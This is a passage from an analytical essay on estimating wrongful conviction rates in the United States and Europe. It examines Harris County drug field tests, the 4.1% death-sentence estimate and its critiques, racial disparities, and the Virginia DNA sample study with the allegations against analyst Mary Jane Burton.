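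We can't infer from either figure whether courts became more accurate, because most of the convictions were many years old. The Registry's count for 2022 passed 250 largely because of 99 drug exonerations in Chicago's Cook County, most of them connected to a police sergeant who had planted drugs and guns on people years earlier.

### Harris County, Texas

The clearest evidence of how much the discovery of wrongful convictions depends on checking comes from Houston, the seat of Harris County. Police there tested suspected drugs at the roadside with kits that cost about $2. According to ProPublica's *Busted* (2016), the cocaine kit also turned blue for more than 80 other compounds, including some acne medicines and household cleaners. Nearly every American jurisdiction barred such results at trial, but the rule rarely mattered in Harris County, where 99.5% of drug-possession convictions came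 from guilty pleas.

In August 2010, two officers found a white crumb on the floor of Amy Albritton's car, and a drug test kit indicated that it was crack cocaine. Albritton told her lawyer she was innocent, but she pleaded guilty within 48 hours of her arrest because the prosecutor offered 45 days in jail and she otherwise faced up to two years in prison. Six months later, a chemist at the Houston police laboratory analyzed the crumb and found no drug in it.

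In a 2013 federal survey, about 62% of crime laboratories did not test drug evidence once the defendant had pleaded guilty. In Houston, the laboratory's drug section manager, James Miller, had everything tested, even if samples sat in a cabinet for years. The laboratory emailed discrepancies to the district attorney's office, where hundreds of notices piled up in an inbox. Inger Chandler, who ran the office's conviction integrity unit, learned of them in early 2014, after a newspaper reporter asked her about a run of odd drug exonerations. She eventually found 416 discrepancies from January 2004 to June 2015 that the office had failed to correct, all in cases that ended in guilty pleas. In 251 of them, the substance was not an illegal drug. Others involved the wrong drug or the wrong weight.

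Even a laboratory report did not guarantee an exoneration. By mid-2016 the unit had struck 119 convictions in which the laboratory had found no illegal drug, and at least 172 still stood. The office could not find some defendants, and others wanted nothing more to do with the courts. Its letter to Albritton went to an old address, and she heard the result from ProPublica's reporters. An appeals court overturned her conviction more than five years after the test. The Registry counted 157 exonerations in the cluster in its 2022 report on race, "nearly 200" in its annual report of 2025 and "nearly 140" in the next one.

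ProPublica also examined 212 Houston police cases in which the substance was not a drug. The median defendant in these cases pleaded guilty four days after arrest, compared with 22 days for defendants who did possess drugs but in whose cases the kit had identified the wrong drug or the weight was wrong. A reviewer who looked only at contested cases would have missed the innocent defendants.

Other places used the same kits. ProPublica confirmed that prosecutors or judges in 13 other cities accepted guilty pleas based on field tests alone, and it estimated that at least 100,000 people a year pleaded guilty to possession in cases that relied on these tests. If 1% of those people had no drugs, that would be at least 1,000 wrongful convictions a year, nearly all unrecorded.

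A county with no such exonerations may have made just as many mistakes. If it destroys its samples after the plea, later testing can't exonerate anyone, however many of its defendants had no drugs. A count of zero is therefore not evidence of accuracy, and ranking counties by exonerations would make the counties that tested their samples after the plea look the least accurate.

Harris County's count is also incomplete, because laboratory tests can reveal a wrongful drug conviction only when the seized material was not an illegal drug. They can't clear a driver whose passenger owned the drugs, or someone on whom police planted real ones. In 2015 the district attorney began refusing guilty pleas in possession cases until the laboratory had reported. Dismissals rose by 31%, mainly because the laboratory was clearing defendants before conviction.

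### The 0.027% figure

Justice Scalia's error rate for felony convictions assumed that wrongful convictions were equally likely to be discovered for every kind of crime. He was quoting Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor, who started from the 340 exonerations known for 1989 to 2003. Marquis raised that number to 4,000 to allow for undiscovered cases and divided it by the 15 million felony convictions in the same period, which gave a rate of 0.027%. The unadjusted count would have given 0.002%.

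Multiplying the known errors by 12 looks less generous when the crimes are separated. Gross and O'Brien list 205 murder and 121 rape exonerations among the 340. If murder and rape made up 2% of the 15 million convictions, there were about 300,000 such convictions and one known exoneration for every 920. The other 14 exonerations came from 14.7 million convictions, or about one in a million. Unless errors are discovered at unequal rates, courts would have to be a thousand times more accurate in burglary and drug cases than in murder and rape cases. Marquis's multiplier gives an error rate of 1.3% for murder and rape alone, still well below the 4.1% that researchers later estimated for death sentences.

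The numerator and denominator also cover different people. Exonerations came about ten years after conviction on average, so many of the 340 had entered prison before 1989 and were not among the 15 million. Most of the wrongly convicted people among the 15 million had not had time to be identified.

### Causes of error

Reformers often rank the causes of wrongful convictions by their frequency among exonerations. Eyewitness misidentification appeared in 88% of the rape exonerations that Gross and O'Brien tabulated, but DNA is useful mainly when the defense says that police have the wrong man. It can't settle whether a woman consented. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 wrongful rape convictions result from mistaken identification and 700 from false claims about consent. If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second are exonerated, misidentification will account for 60 of the 67 exonerations, or about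 90%, but only 30% of the wrongful convictions.

Even the true share of false convictions that involve mistaken eyewitnesses would not show how risky eyewitness evidence is. Rape victims usually survive and identify their attacker, so most correct rape convictions rest on identifications too. Gross and O'Brien make the same point about confessions that police obtain under pressure. Some are false, but most could be true, and nobody has the data on ordinary cases needed to tell.

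The ranking of causes has changed over time. Mistaken identification appeared in 64% of exonerations from 1989 to 2003 but in only 27% of the whole list by 2026, behind perjury or false accusation (65%) and official misconduct (about 61%). Part of the decline is a real improvement, because laboratories now test DNA before rape trials. The rest is at least partly due to the discovery of different errors, such as those in the Chicago and Houston police scandals. The Registry codes a cause only when it has positive evidence, so it misses some instances of every cause.

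### Race

Judging from exonerations, Gross, Possley and colleagues calculate that innocent Black Americans are seven times as likely as innocent white Americans to be convicted of a serious crime. The ratio is about seven and a half for murder, almost eight for rape and 19 for drug crimes. These ratios compare rates per resident, so they depend on local crime rates and whom police stop, as well as on how courts decide. The gaps in the false discovery rate, the share of convictions that are wrongful, are smaller. Black people convicted of murder were about 80% more likely to be innocent than others convicted of murder. Black prisoners convicted of sexual assault were more than three times as likely to be innocent as white ones.

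All of these ratios assume that the same share of errors comes to light in each group. Bjerk and Helland (2019), in *What Can DNA Exonerations Tell Us About Racial Differences in Wrongful Conviction Rates?*, examined what happens if that is false. They compared Black and white people convicted in the same state and year, from 1983 to 1997, early enough for most DNA exonerations to have occurred. They could observe only the number of DNA exonerations per conviction, which is again the true error rate multiplied by the discovery probability. The Black-to-white ratio of this number was 2.74 for rape and 0.75 for murder, though the murder ratio was statistically indistinguishable from 1. Dividing each ratio by an assumed ratio of discovery probabilities gives the ratio of error rates.

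| Assumed discovery probability, Black relative to white | Implied error rate for rape, Black relative to white | Implied error rate for murder, Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The rape result stays statistically significant unless innocent Black convicts were at least 50% more likely to be exonerated than innocent white ones. The estimated gap would disappear entirely only if they were 2.74 times as likely. Bjerk and Helland doubt the difference was that large, because exoneration in rape cases depends mainly on whether anyone kept the biological evidence, which probably had little to do with the defendant's race.

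They also reasoned that if the system favored innocent Black convicts, it would free them sooner, but the unadjusted delay was about two years longer for Black exonerees. For rape, adjusting for the year of conviction removed most of that difference.

A longer sentence can increase both the delay and the chance of discovery, which weakens this second argument. Suppose 2% of innocent prisoners are exonerated each year and nobody pursues a case after release. Over a 10-year sentence, 18% would be exonerated, after about five years on average. Over a 25-year sentence, 40% would be, after about 12 years. The group with longer sentences would be exonerated more slowly but more than twice as often, enough to shrink the rape ratio from 2.7 to about 1.3. Bjerk and Helland found similar sentences for Black and white rape convicts overall but had no data on the innocent ones. Gross, Possley and colleagues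 report that Black sexual assault exonerees had received much longer sentences than white ones.

Unequal discovery could therefore explain part of the rape gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because cross-racial identification is a known source of extra error. White witnesses are worse at telling Black strangers apart than white strangers. Of 207 Black sexual assault exonerees, 128 had been convicted of raping white women, and mistaken identification contributed to 101 of those convictions. Rapes of white women by Black men are well under a tenth of all rapes.

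The evidence on murder is much less clear. About 60% of DNA exonerations for murder also involved a rape, but prosecutors bring both charges in only a tiny fraction of murder cases. DNA exonerations are therefore weak evidence about shootings, and the mix of murders may differ by race. Bjerk and Helland still found no significant racial gap when they included exonerations without DNA, which conflicts with the Registry's 80% figure. Differences between places might explain some of the conflict. A handful of big-city review units have produced most of the recent exonerations of Black people who had served decades for murder. In a national comparison, their extra searching could look like extra error. Comparing cases within states partly avoids this problem.

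The ratio of 19 for drug crimes depends largely on a few places. Three-quarters of the 554 drug exonerations were Harris County laboratory cases or involved people framed by police, mostly in three scandals. Unequal searching for wrongful convictions is less of a concern in Harris County, because its laboratory tested samples whatever the defendant's race. Black people were 20% of the county's residents but 62% of those exonerated there, so their exoneration rate per resident was about 6.5 times that of everyone else. Locating the defendants after testing may have introduced some bias, but the disparity probably arose mostly from whom police chose to search for drugs.

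### European registries

Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026), in *European exonerations*, describe a registry of 144 cases from 20 countries, not including the United Kingdom. Exoneration came an average of 11.8 years after conviction, and 56% of the cases involved murder, attempted murder or manslaughter. Because court files are mostly closed, the registry relies on public sources such as newspapers and published judgments, which are more likely to cover serious crimes. A search found no exonerations since 1970 in Belgium, Croatia or Portugal.

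False confessions were the most common cause, at 35% of cases, compared with 13% in the American registry. Schneider and colleagues caution that all the European registry's founders specialize in false confessions and may have been more likely to come across such cases. They also think the 17% figure for official misconduct is too low, because public sources seldom mention misconduct.

A formal review body helped in only 12 of the European registry's 144 cases. The United Kingdom's registry, which also starts with convictions from 1970, has 507 cases. Toglia and colleagues report that 260 convictions in its records were overturned after referral by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that can send cases back to the appeal courts. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the European registry excludes convictions overturned on ordinary appeal and 97 of the British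 cases come from a single scandal over faulty Post Office accounts. But the 260 referred cases alone outnumber all the cases recorded for the 20 other countries.

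## Estimating wrongful death sentences with survival analysis

A registry can't supply an error rate for most crimes, because hardly anyone searches for the errors. Death sentences are an exception, and in 2014 Gross and colleagues used them to estimate that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Only 1.6% of the people in their data had been exonerated. Some of the gap consists of exonerations that had not happened yet, but most of it consists of exonerations that probably never would, because the search for errors stopped when the prisoner left death row.

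### Why death row suits the method

Nearly every death sentence follows a jury trial, and even defendants who plead guilty go through a sentencing hearing that resembles a trial. Appeal courts review every death sentence, usually more than once, and prisoners almost always have a lawyer while on death row. Lawyers are more likely to pursue a plausible claim of innocence if the client faces execution, and judges and governors are more likely to accept it.

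This attention fades once the threat of execution ends. Judging from sentences imposed between 1973 and 1995, courts eventually overturn the judgments against more than two-thirds of people sentenced to death, and most of these people then stay in prison for life. Their chance of exoneration falls to roughly that of other convicted murderers. The probability that an innocent person sentenced to death will be found innocent therefore depends heavily on how long he stays on death row.

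Gross and colleagues estimated the share of people sentenced to death who would be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution indefinitely. If scrutiny on death row eventually uncovers nearly every error, this share approximates the false discovery rate of death sentences.

### The data

The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics records when and how each person sentenced to death since 1973 left death row. Gross and colleagues combined these records with a list of exonerations from the nonprofit Death Penalty Information Center. The table shows what had happened by the end of 2004 to the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004.

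| Status | People | Share | Average years on death row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% | 10.5 |
| Removed from death row, still in prison | 2,675 | 35.8% | 5.4 |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% | 10.7 |
| Died of suicide or natural causes on death row | 298 | 4.0% | 7.7 |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% | 6.7 |

Of the 117 exonerations, 107 happened under threat of execution. These include every case in which the proceedings that cleared the prisoner began while he was on death row, even if they ended later. Louisiana sentenced John Thompson to death in 1985. In 2001 he sought a new trial based on new evidence, but the court only reduced his sentence to life imprisonment. He appealed and won an acquittal in 2003. Gross and colleagues count his exoneration as under threat and date it to his removal from death row.

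The other 10 exonerations resulted from proceedings that began after the threat had ended. Gross and colleagues compared the two groups using a Cox model, which compares exoneration rates at the same time since conviction. Prisoners no longer under threat were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those on death row (hazard ratio 0.131, 95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.266). The interval is wide because the smaller group had only 10 exonerations.

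The ratio depends partly on the rule for classifying cases. The gap would have been smaller if Thompson and others like him had counted as no longer under threat. But the rule makes sense because the question is whether the threat of execution prompted the search that freed them.

### From 1.6% to 4.1%

The raw figure of 1.6% is too low partly because many of the prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two. Gross and O'Brien avoided this problem in 2008 by using only old sentences. They found 54 exonerations among 2,394 people sentenced in the 1970s and early 1980s, or 2.3%, according to *Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021), a review of attempts to estimate the wrongful conviction rate. About 95% of death row exonerations had come within 20 years of conviction, which left few still to come among these older cases.

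Using old sentences corrects for delay but not for searches that ended early. The 2014 study tried to correct for both with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which also lets lenders use young loans without counting them as good. The event was exoneration under threat of execution. Prisoners were censored if they were executed, died of other causes, received a lesser sentence or were still on death row when the study ended. The event in a medical study is usually death, but here it was a good outcome for an innocent prisoner, and moving him off death row acted like a treatment that made it less likely.

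An invented example shows what the method does with resentenced prisoners. A state sentences 1,000 people to death and exonerates 20 of them (2%) in the first 10 years. It then resentences 480 of the remaining 980 to life imprisonment, and nobody investigates their cases again. Of the 500 who stay on death row, the state exonerates 10 (2%) in the next 10 years.

The raw rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or 4.0%, because the method assumes that 2% of the 480 would also have been exonerated if they had stayed. The correct answer would be 3% if all 480 were guilty, and 4.9% if 4% of them would have been exonerated, twice the rate among the prisoners who stayed.

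With the real data, the estimate was 4.1% by 21.4 years after conviction, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. That is about 307 of the 7,482 people sentenced to death, 190 more than had been exonerated.

The later part of this estimate comes from a small number of early cases. Only people sentenced by mid-1983 could have spent 21.4 years on death row before the study ended, and 216 people stayed longer than that. The method assumes that people sentenced in the 1990s would have had the same chance of exoneration in their second decade on death row as those sentenced in the 1970s.

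### Were the prisoners who left death row typical?

As with loans, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is right only if those who left would have had the same later hazards as those who stayed. This is plausible for prisoners who died of natural causes and for those still under observation when the study ended. Gross and colleagues doubt it is true of the other two groups.

Executed prisoners are probably guilty more often than those who stayed on death row, because lawyers and courts look harder for mistakes as an execution approaches. Treating executed prisoners as typical would make the estimated rate of wrongful death sentences too high. Prisoners who received a lesser sentence are probably innocent more often, since judges and governors consider doubts about guilt when deciding whether to overturn a conviction or commute a sentence. Treating them as typical would make the estimate too low.

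To see which bias is larger, the researchers calculated outcomes for a cohort, treating execution and resentencing as competing events. By 21.4 years after conviction, 2.2% of the cohort had been exonerated under threat, 23.8% had been executed and 48.3% had been resentenced. The 2.2% is close to the 2.3% that Gross and O'Brien found by counting old cases, as expected, because both figures describe exonerations that actually occurred.

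They then added the exonerations that would have occurred if nobody had left. They assumed that executed prisoners had no chance of exoneration and that resentenced prisoners had some multiple, m, of the 2.2% average:

estimated rate = 2.2% + (23.8% × 0) + (48.3% × m × 2.2%)

A multiple of 1.77 gives 4.1%, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Gross and colleagues consider a multiple of 2 reasonable, and the table also shows other multiples.

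| Multiple of the average | Assumed chance that a resentenced prisoner would have been exonerated | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 1.77 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 5.4% |

(For a multiple of 2 the paper gives 4.4%, probably because of rounding.)

Most prisoners left death row before the search for errors was complete, which keeps the 2.2% average low and makes a multiple of 1.77 less demanding than it sounds. That multiple requires that further scrutiny would have freed 3.9% of the resentenced prisoners, slightly less than the estimated 4.1% for everyone sentenced to death. If people whom full scrutiny would free were exactly as common among resentenced prisoners as in the whole cohort, their rate x would satisfy x = 2.2% + (48.3% × x), which gives 4.3%.

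The check therefore works if resentenced prisoners were innocent about as often as people sentenced to death in general, but there is reason to think they were innocent more often. In interviews with jurors from capital cases, lingering doubt about guilt was the strongest available predictor of a vote for life imprisonment, and judges may react to doubt in the same way.

But retrials could have the opposite effect. When a court overturns a conviction, prosecutors must decide whether to try the defendant again. If the evidence is weak, the case may end in a dismissal or an acquittal, which counts as an exoneration. Those who return to prison for life include people convicted by a second jury, so innocent people may be rarer among them. If innocent people were half as common in this group as in the whole cohort, the estimate would fall to 2.9%.

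The data don't show how much of the low exoneration rate after removal from death row is due to reduced scrutiny and how much to a lower rate of innocence among resentenced prisoners. The ratio of 0.131 means that scrutiny fell by a factor of nearly eight if resentenced prisoners were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, or nearly four if they were half as likely.

Assuming that no executed prisoner could have been exonerated biases the estimate downward. If 4.1% of the 1,320 people executed between 1977 and the study had been innocent, that would be 54 people. Gross and colleagues think the true number is much smaller, but they are almost certain that several were innocent.

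### Guilty people on the list

The study uses exoneration as its reference standard for innocence, but some exonerated people may be guilty. Gross and colleagues knew of one such case, which had already been reclassified, and simulated the effect of others. The estimate would be 3.7% (interval 3.3% to 4.0%) if 10% of exonerated prisoners were guilty, and 3.3% (2.8% to 3.7%) if 20% were. It falls in proportion to the share who are guilty. The simulation's intervals are narrower than the one around the original estimate, so they evidently leave out that estimate's sampling error.

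The law professor Paul Cassell thinks that guilty people are a serious problem for the estimate. Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?*, points out that the Death Penalty Information Center lists people whose convictions were overturned and who were then acquitted, or whose charges were dropped. Some won because the evidence was insufficient, which is different from being innocent. He names four examples:

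- **Jay Smith** won his release because prosecutors had withheld evidence. A federal court later wrote that the withheld evidence did not reduce its confidence that he was guilty.
- **John Skelton** won in a Texas court that still saw a "strong suspicion or probability" that he had committed the crime.
- **Steven Smith** won in Illinois, where the court explained that a finding of not guilty expresses no view about innocence.
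- **Robert Cox** won in Florida despite what the court called a strong suspicion that he was the killer.

These cases show that the list contains people whose innocence nobody has established, but not how many of them are guilty. If all four were guilty and everyone else on the list was innocent, the 4.1% estimate would fall only to about 4.0%. Lowering it to 3.3% would require more than 20 of the 117 to be guilty. Cassell presents the four as illustrations, so there may well be more such cases.

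Zalman and Norris describe a stricter count for Texas by Daniel Benson and colleagues, who found that 12 of the 1,071 people sentenced to death there since 1972 had been exonerated and judged 10 of the 12 to be "actually innocent". Those 10 are 0.9% of the people sentenced. This figure isn't corrected for delay or for prisoners who left death row, so it should be compared with the national 1.6%, not with 4.1%. If 2 in 12 exonerations nationally also involved people who weren't clearly innocent, the 4.1% estimate would fall to 3.4%, but this is only a rough guide because the proportion comes from just 12 cases.

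Gross and colleagues also defend exoneration as a measure in its own right. It captures how often courts sentence someone to death and the legal system later finds that person not guilty, whether or not the person was actually innocent. The 4.1% figure is better supported as an estimate of that rate than as an estimate of innocence.

### Is 4.1% a conservative estimate?

The opposite mistake is to treat innocent people as guilty because nobody freed them. The study makes two assumptions that cannot be literally true: that every innocent prisoner with a plausible claim gets a legal campaign, and that every such campaign succeeds if the prisoner stays under threat of execution for 21.4 years.

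These two kinds of mistake can be combined in one formula. Let g be the share of exonerated prisoners who are guilty, and d the share of innocent prisoners who would be exonerated within 21.4 years if they all stayed on death row. Then

true rate = 4.1% × (1 − g) / d

If g is 20% and d is 100%, the rate is 3.3%. If g is zero and d is 80%, it is 5.1%. If g is 20% and d is 80%, the mistakes cancel and the rate is 4.1%.

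Gross and colleagues argue that innocent prisoners who were never exonerated probably outnumber guilty prisoners who were, because 216 people stayed on death row beyond 21.4 years and only 107 were exonerated while under threat of execution. The counts alone don't establish this, since the researchers don't know how many of the 216 were innocent, but a calculation with proportions supports their claim. If 20% of exonerated prisoners were guilty, they would make up 0.8% of everyone sentenced to death. About 0.9% of those not exonerated would have to be innocent to offset them, which is only two of the 216 if they are typical of that group.

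Some innocent prisoners wait longer than 21.4 years. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that Ohio sentenced Elwood Jones to death in 1996 for the murder of Rhoda Nathan. A judge granted him a new trial in December 2022 because prosecutors had withheld thousands of pages of evidence, and a prosecutor dismissed the case in December 2025. Jones had spent 27 years on death row. The 2014 study includes him in its cohort as a prisoner still awaiting an outcome.

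A late exoneration such as his raises the curve above 4.1%, but one case isn't enough to estimate by how much. It also wouldn't correct an error in the assumption about resentenced prisoners, on which nearly half of the estimate depends. Of the 4.1 percentage points, only 2.2 correspond to exonerations under threat of execution that a cohort would actually experience. The other 1.9 correspond to exonerations that Gross and colleagues infer would have happened if nobody had left death row.

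The words "at least" are therefore too strong. If resentenced prisoners had only the average 2.2% chance of exoneration and 20% of exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would be 2.6%. A safer minimum is about 1.8%, which is the 2.2% reduced by a fifth to exclude guilty people, assuming that resentenced prisoners had no chance of exoneration. The 4.1% figure is better read as a reasonable central estimate that is more uncertain than its confidence interval suggests.

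### An alternative model and later data

A reviewer of an early draft proposed a different model, which Gross and colleagues describe in a footnote. It treats the start of a campaign to free a prisoner as a separate process, because only some people sentenced to death ever have one. In the formula above, this model would estimate part of d from data instead of setting it at 100%. If 70% of innocent prisoners had campaigns and 90% of those campaigns eventually succeeded, d would be 63%, and a measured rate of 4.1% would imply a true rate of 6.5%.

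Gross and colleagues called the idea insightful and said it would be a valuable test of their results, but it needs more complete data than they had. An analyst would have to know which prisoners' cases had been seriously investigated, including those where the investigation failed. The model also assumes that innocence and removal from death row are independent, which is the weakest assumption in the original study.

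Zalman and Norris, who tried to include virtually every American study of the wrongful conviction rate, list no later re-estimate of the 4.1% figure. Gross and colleagues counted 143 exonerations since 1973, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Innocence Epidemic* (2021) analyzes 185. These totals can't replace the 117 in the original calculation, because they include people sentenced after 2004. An update would also need to account for when and how everyone else left death row. With those records, an analyst could follow people sentenced in the 1990s for more than 20 years and check whether they resembled the older group that determined the end of the original curve.

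That check matters because the error rate may have changed. Hughes (2014), in *How Many People Are Wrongly Convicted?*, notes that the estimate assumes a constant rate of wrongful death sentences over four decades. Gross and colleagues found no specific evidence that the rate had changed, but acknowledged that the number and distribution of death sentences had shifted greatly.

Cassell argues that the rate must have fallen, because police now test DNA before trial, many states require them to record interrogations, and forensic laboratories have improved. Earlier DNA testing has probably lowered the rate only modestly, since just 18 of 142 death row exonerations (13%) had come from DNA tests after conviction. If earlier testing had prevented all of those errors and no others, the 4.1% estimate would fall to about 3.6%. The other reforms may have prevented more errors, but nobody has measured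 their effect on death sentences.

### Why the figure doesn't apply to other crimes

The method depends on intense scrutiny that prisoners on death row receive and other prisoners never do. Applying its result to other prisoners would require knowing whether courts make mistakes equally often in capital and other cases, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Police and prosecutors are under more pressure to solve a murder than a burglary, so they may pursue a murder case even when the evidence is weak. Gross and colleagues think this could make errors more common in murder cases, especially capital ones, but they know of no data that confirm or refute the idea.

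Gross and O'Brien doubt that closer review alone explains why death sentences are so overrepresented among exonerations. If it did, equally careful review of prison sentences would have produced about 87,000 exonerations outside death row from 1989 to 2003, instead of the 266 on record. They suspect that capital cases also produce more errors.

Even for capital murder, the 4.1% figure covers only defendants who received a death sentence. Fewer than half of those convicted of capital murder are sentenced to death (49% in a study of Missouri, 31% in New Jersey and 29% in Philadelphia). Since jurors with doubts tend to choose life imprisonment, Gross and colleagues conclude that innocent people must be more common among defendants whom juries spare. Those defendants never face the threat of execution that prompts most exonerations, so the same method can't measure how many of them are innocent.

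## Why estimates of the wrongful conviction rate disagree

Outside death row, estimates of the wrongful conviction rate differ by a factor of several hundred. At the high end, Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions*, used DNA tests of old samples to estimate a rate of 11.6% for sexual assault cases in Virginia. At the low end, Cassell calculates about 0.03% for violent crimes in the United States today, building on an earlier estimate by Michael Risinger for capital rape-murders. Between them are an anonymous survey of Pennsylvania prisoners by Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway, and an analysis of innocence claims in North Carolina by Thomas, in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*

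| Source | Estimate | Population | What counts as an error | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | 11.6% | Virginia convictions with a sexual assault component, 1973–1987 | A DNA result that supports innocence | Tests of stored samples, whether or not anyone claimed innocence |
| Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway | 6% | Convictions of people entering Pennsylvania state prisons | The prisoner's own claim of innocence | Anonymous survey |
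| Gross and colleagues | 4.1% | American death sentences, 1973–2004 | Exoneration | Legal review on death row, with a correction for early departures |
| Risinger | 3.3% to 5% | Capital rape-murders, 1980s | DNA exoneration, plus an allowance for other errors | Prisoners' own legal campaigns |
| Thomas | 0.125% to 0.5% | North Carolina felons, 2007–2016 | Factual innocence | Applications to a state commission |
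| Cassell | 0.016% to 0.062% | American convictions for violent crime today | Wrong person, or no crime | Calculation from older exonerations |

Only the Virginia researchers had physical evidence from a large group of convictions that nobody had picked out as doubtful.

### The Virginia samples

Virginia destroyed almost all its forensic evidence from the 1970s and 1980s. But Mary Jane Burton, who typed blood and other body fluids at the state crime laboratory, had attached swab heads and cloth clippings to the worksheets in her case files. Former colleagues recalled that she showed the samples to juries when she testified. According to *A crime lab scientist's work exonerated 13 people* (Paviour, 2023), this became known in 2001 in the case of Marvin Anderson, who had spent 15 years in prison for a rape. DNA from the swabs in his file cleared him.

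After further exonerations, the governor ordered tests in every eligible case. *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) describes how staff searched more than 534,000 paper files and found about 3,000 with samples. Of these, 2,100 named a suspect and 740 had led to a felony conviction. Keeping only homicides and sexual assaults left 634 cases with 715 convictions.

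| DNA result, 2012 | Sexual assault | Homicide without sexual assault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable result | 195 | 270 | 465 |
| Pointed to the convicted person | 187 | 7 | 194 |
| Excluded the convicted person, but did not support innocence | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Excluded the convicted person and supported innocence | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Total | 422 | 293 | 715 |

People have quoted this study as finding a rate of 5%, 8% or 15%, and all three figures come from the table. Dividing 38 by all 715 convictions gives 5%. Dividing 33 by the 422 sexual assault convictions gives 8%, and dividing 33 by the 227 of those with a usable result gives 15%. Using either of the lower figures means counting every conviction without a usable result as correct, which is like counting every young loan as good. Using the highest means assuming that those convictions would have turned out like the ones with a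 usable result.

The 2012 researchers worked almost entirely from laboratory files, which seldom described the crime in detail. For the 2017 study, they sought records from 56 courthouses and reclassified 14 convictions whose DNA results had seemed to support innocence. In one rape case, the man whose DNA was missing had confessed to attempted rape, and his codefendant had pleaded guilty and testified that both took part. A urologist testified that the man might have been impotent at the time, which could explain the missing DNA.

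The new analysis covered 430 convictions with a sexual assault component, of which 231 had a usable DNA result. The DNA supported a claim of wrongful conviction in 29 of the 231, or 12.6%. Weighting the cases to match all 430 by age and type of offense lowered this to 11.6%. Even if all 199 convictions without a usable result were correct, the rate would be 29 in 430, or 6.7%.

Cassell objects that Walsh and colleagues added five exonerations from Burton's files that predated the testing program. If all five are among the 29, removing them lowers the unweighted rate to 24 in 226, or 10.6%. But leaving them out would exclude known errors from the group under study. Adding them would bias the rate only if earlier tests had also confirmed some convictions that Walsh and colleagues failed to add, and they found no sign of this.

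Cassell also doubts that the surviving samples were typical. Police may have sent Burton evidence mainly in disputed cases, and she may have kept clippings mainly when she expected to testify. Roman and colleagues had reported in 2012 that supervisors remembered cases going to analysts at random and that attaching clippings was part of her routine. This is better evidence about how cases were assigned to analysts than about which samples she kept. Virginia has since identified 7,545 cases that Burton handled, more than twice the number of files with samples. Many of the other cases may have contained nothing worth keeping, but nobody has shown that her decision to keep samples was unrelated to how contested a case was.

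Walsh and colleagues argued that the result might apply outside Virginia by comparing the share of felony cases that courts dismissed. The share was 33% in Virginia and averaged 16% in the other states, a difference they report as not statistically significant. This comparison is very weak support for their argument, because the dismissal rate for all felonies is a very poor measure of mistakes in rape convictions.

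### Why an exclusion may not prove innocence

A DNA test can show that semen on a swab came from someone other than the convicted man. That clears him if there was one attacker and the semen must be the attacker's. It proves much less if there were several attackers, or if the semen could have come from a consensual partner.

In a 1977 case, a woman reported that two men had raped her, and she identified both suspects only after hypnosis. The DNA matched one suspect and excluded the other, who may have been innocent or may have taken part without leaving semen. Such cases strongly affected the 2012 results. In a statistical model of the sexual assault convictions, the predicted chance of a result supporting innocence was 11% when one person had been convicted of the crime, 33% for two people and 79% for three.

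The courthouse records removed only some of these doubtful cases. Researchers had no new file for seven of the convictions they still counted as probable errors, and the files for another eight contained nothing that could have changed the classification. If the DNA was missing for a reason other than innocence in half of these 15 cases, the rate would fall to about 9%.

Walsh and colleagues call their estimates a possible upper bound because some of the 29 may be guilty. But a DNA match doesn't prove guilt. If a woman had consensual sex with a man and then falsely accused him of rape, the semen would match his DNA, and the study would count his conviction as correct. Such errors lower the estimates, and nobody knows how common they were.

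### The analyst who kept the evidence

In 2023 the podcast *Admissible* publicized allegations by Gina Demas, who had trained under Burton in the 1970s. Demas said that Burton skipped essential controls and falsified results, and reporters found paperwork that supported her account. Another former colleague, Deanne Dabbs, told them she knew of problems with Burton's work but nothing as serious as changed results. Burton had died in 1999.

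Some of the allegations concern men whom Burton's own samples later cleared. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Podcast Allegations* includes the claim that her first tests excluded Winston Scott, and that she then reran them and reported a result that included him. At his trial she attributed the change to bacteria on a pair of jeans. She also allegedly testified in Willie Davidson's case that her tests would have excluded 42% of the population, when they would have excluded nobody.

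These are still allegations, and old records may not be enough to settle them. The department's *SAC Review Committee Presentation* lists Burton's personnel file, any complaints about her and a laboratory logbook among the records the department doesn't have.

Virginia is now reviewing Mary Jane Burton's work. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Mary Jane Burton (MJB) Case File Review Status* (2026) reports that by July 15, 2026, staff had gone through all 7,545 known case files. They had identified 199 cases with some indication that Burton testified and 5,124 named suspects, but had not yet determined how many of the suspects were convicted. WHRO's *Landmark DNA case is among Virginia executions being examined* describes eight executions that a panel will also review. Shawn Armbrust of the Mid-Atlantic Innocence Project did an initial review of those eight cases in 2024 and did not find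 that Burton's involvement had affected the outcomes.

The allegations matter for the 11.6% estimate because it assumes that the survival of evidence is unrelated to whether the conviction was wrong. If Burton altered results, she caused some of the errors in the cases whose evidence she preserved. Her cases would then contain more wrongful convictions than those of other analysts, whose samples are gone.

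The statewide rate is a weighted average:

statewide rate = b × (rate in Burton's cases) + (1 − b) × (rate in other cases)

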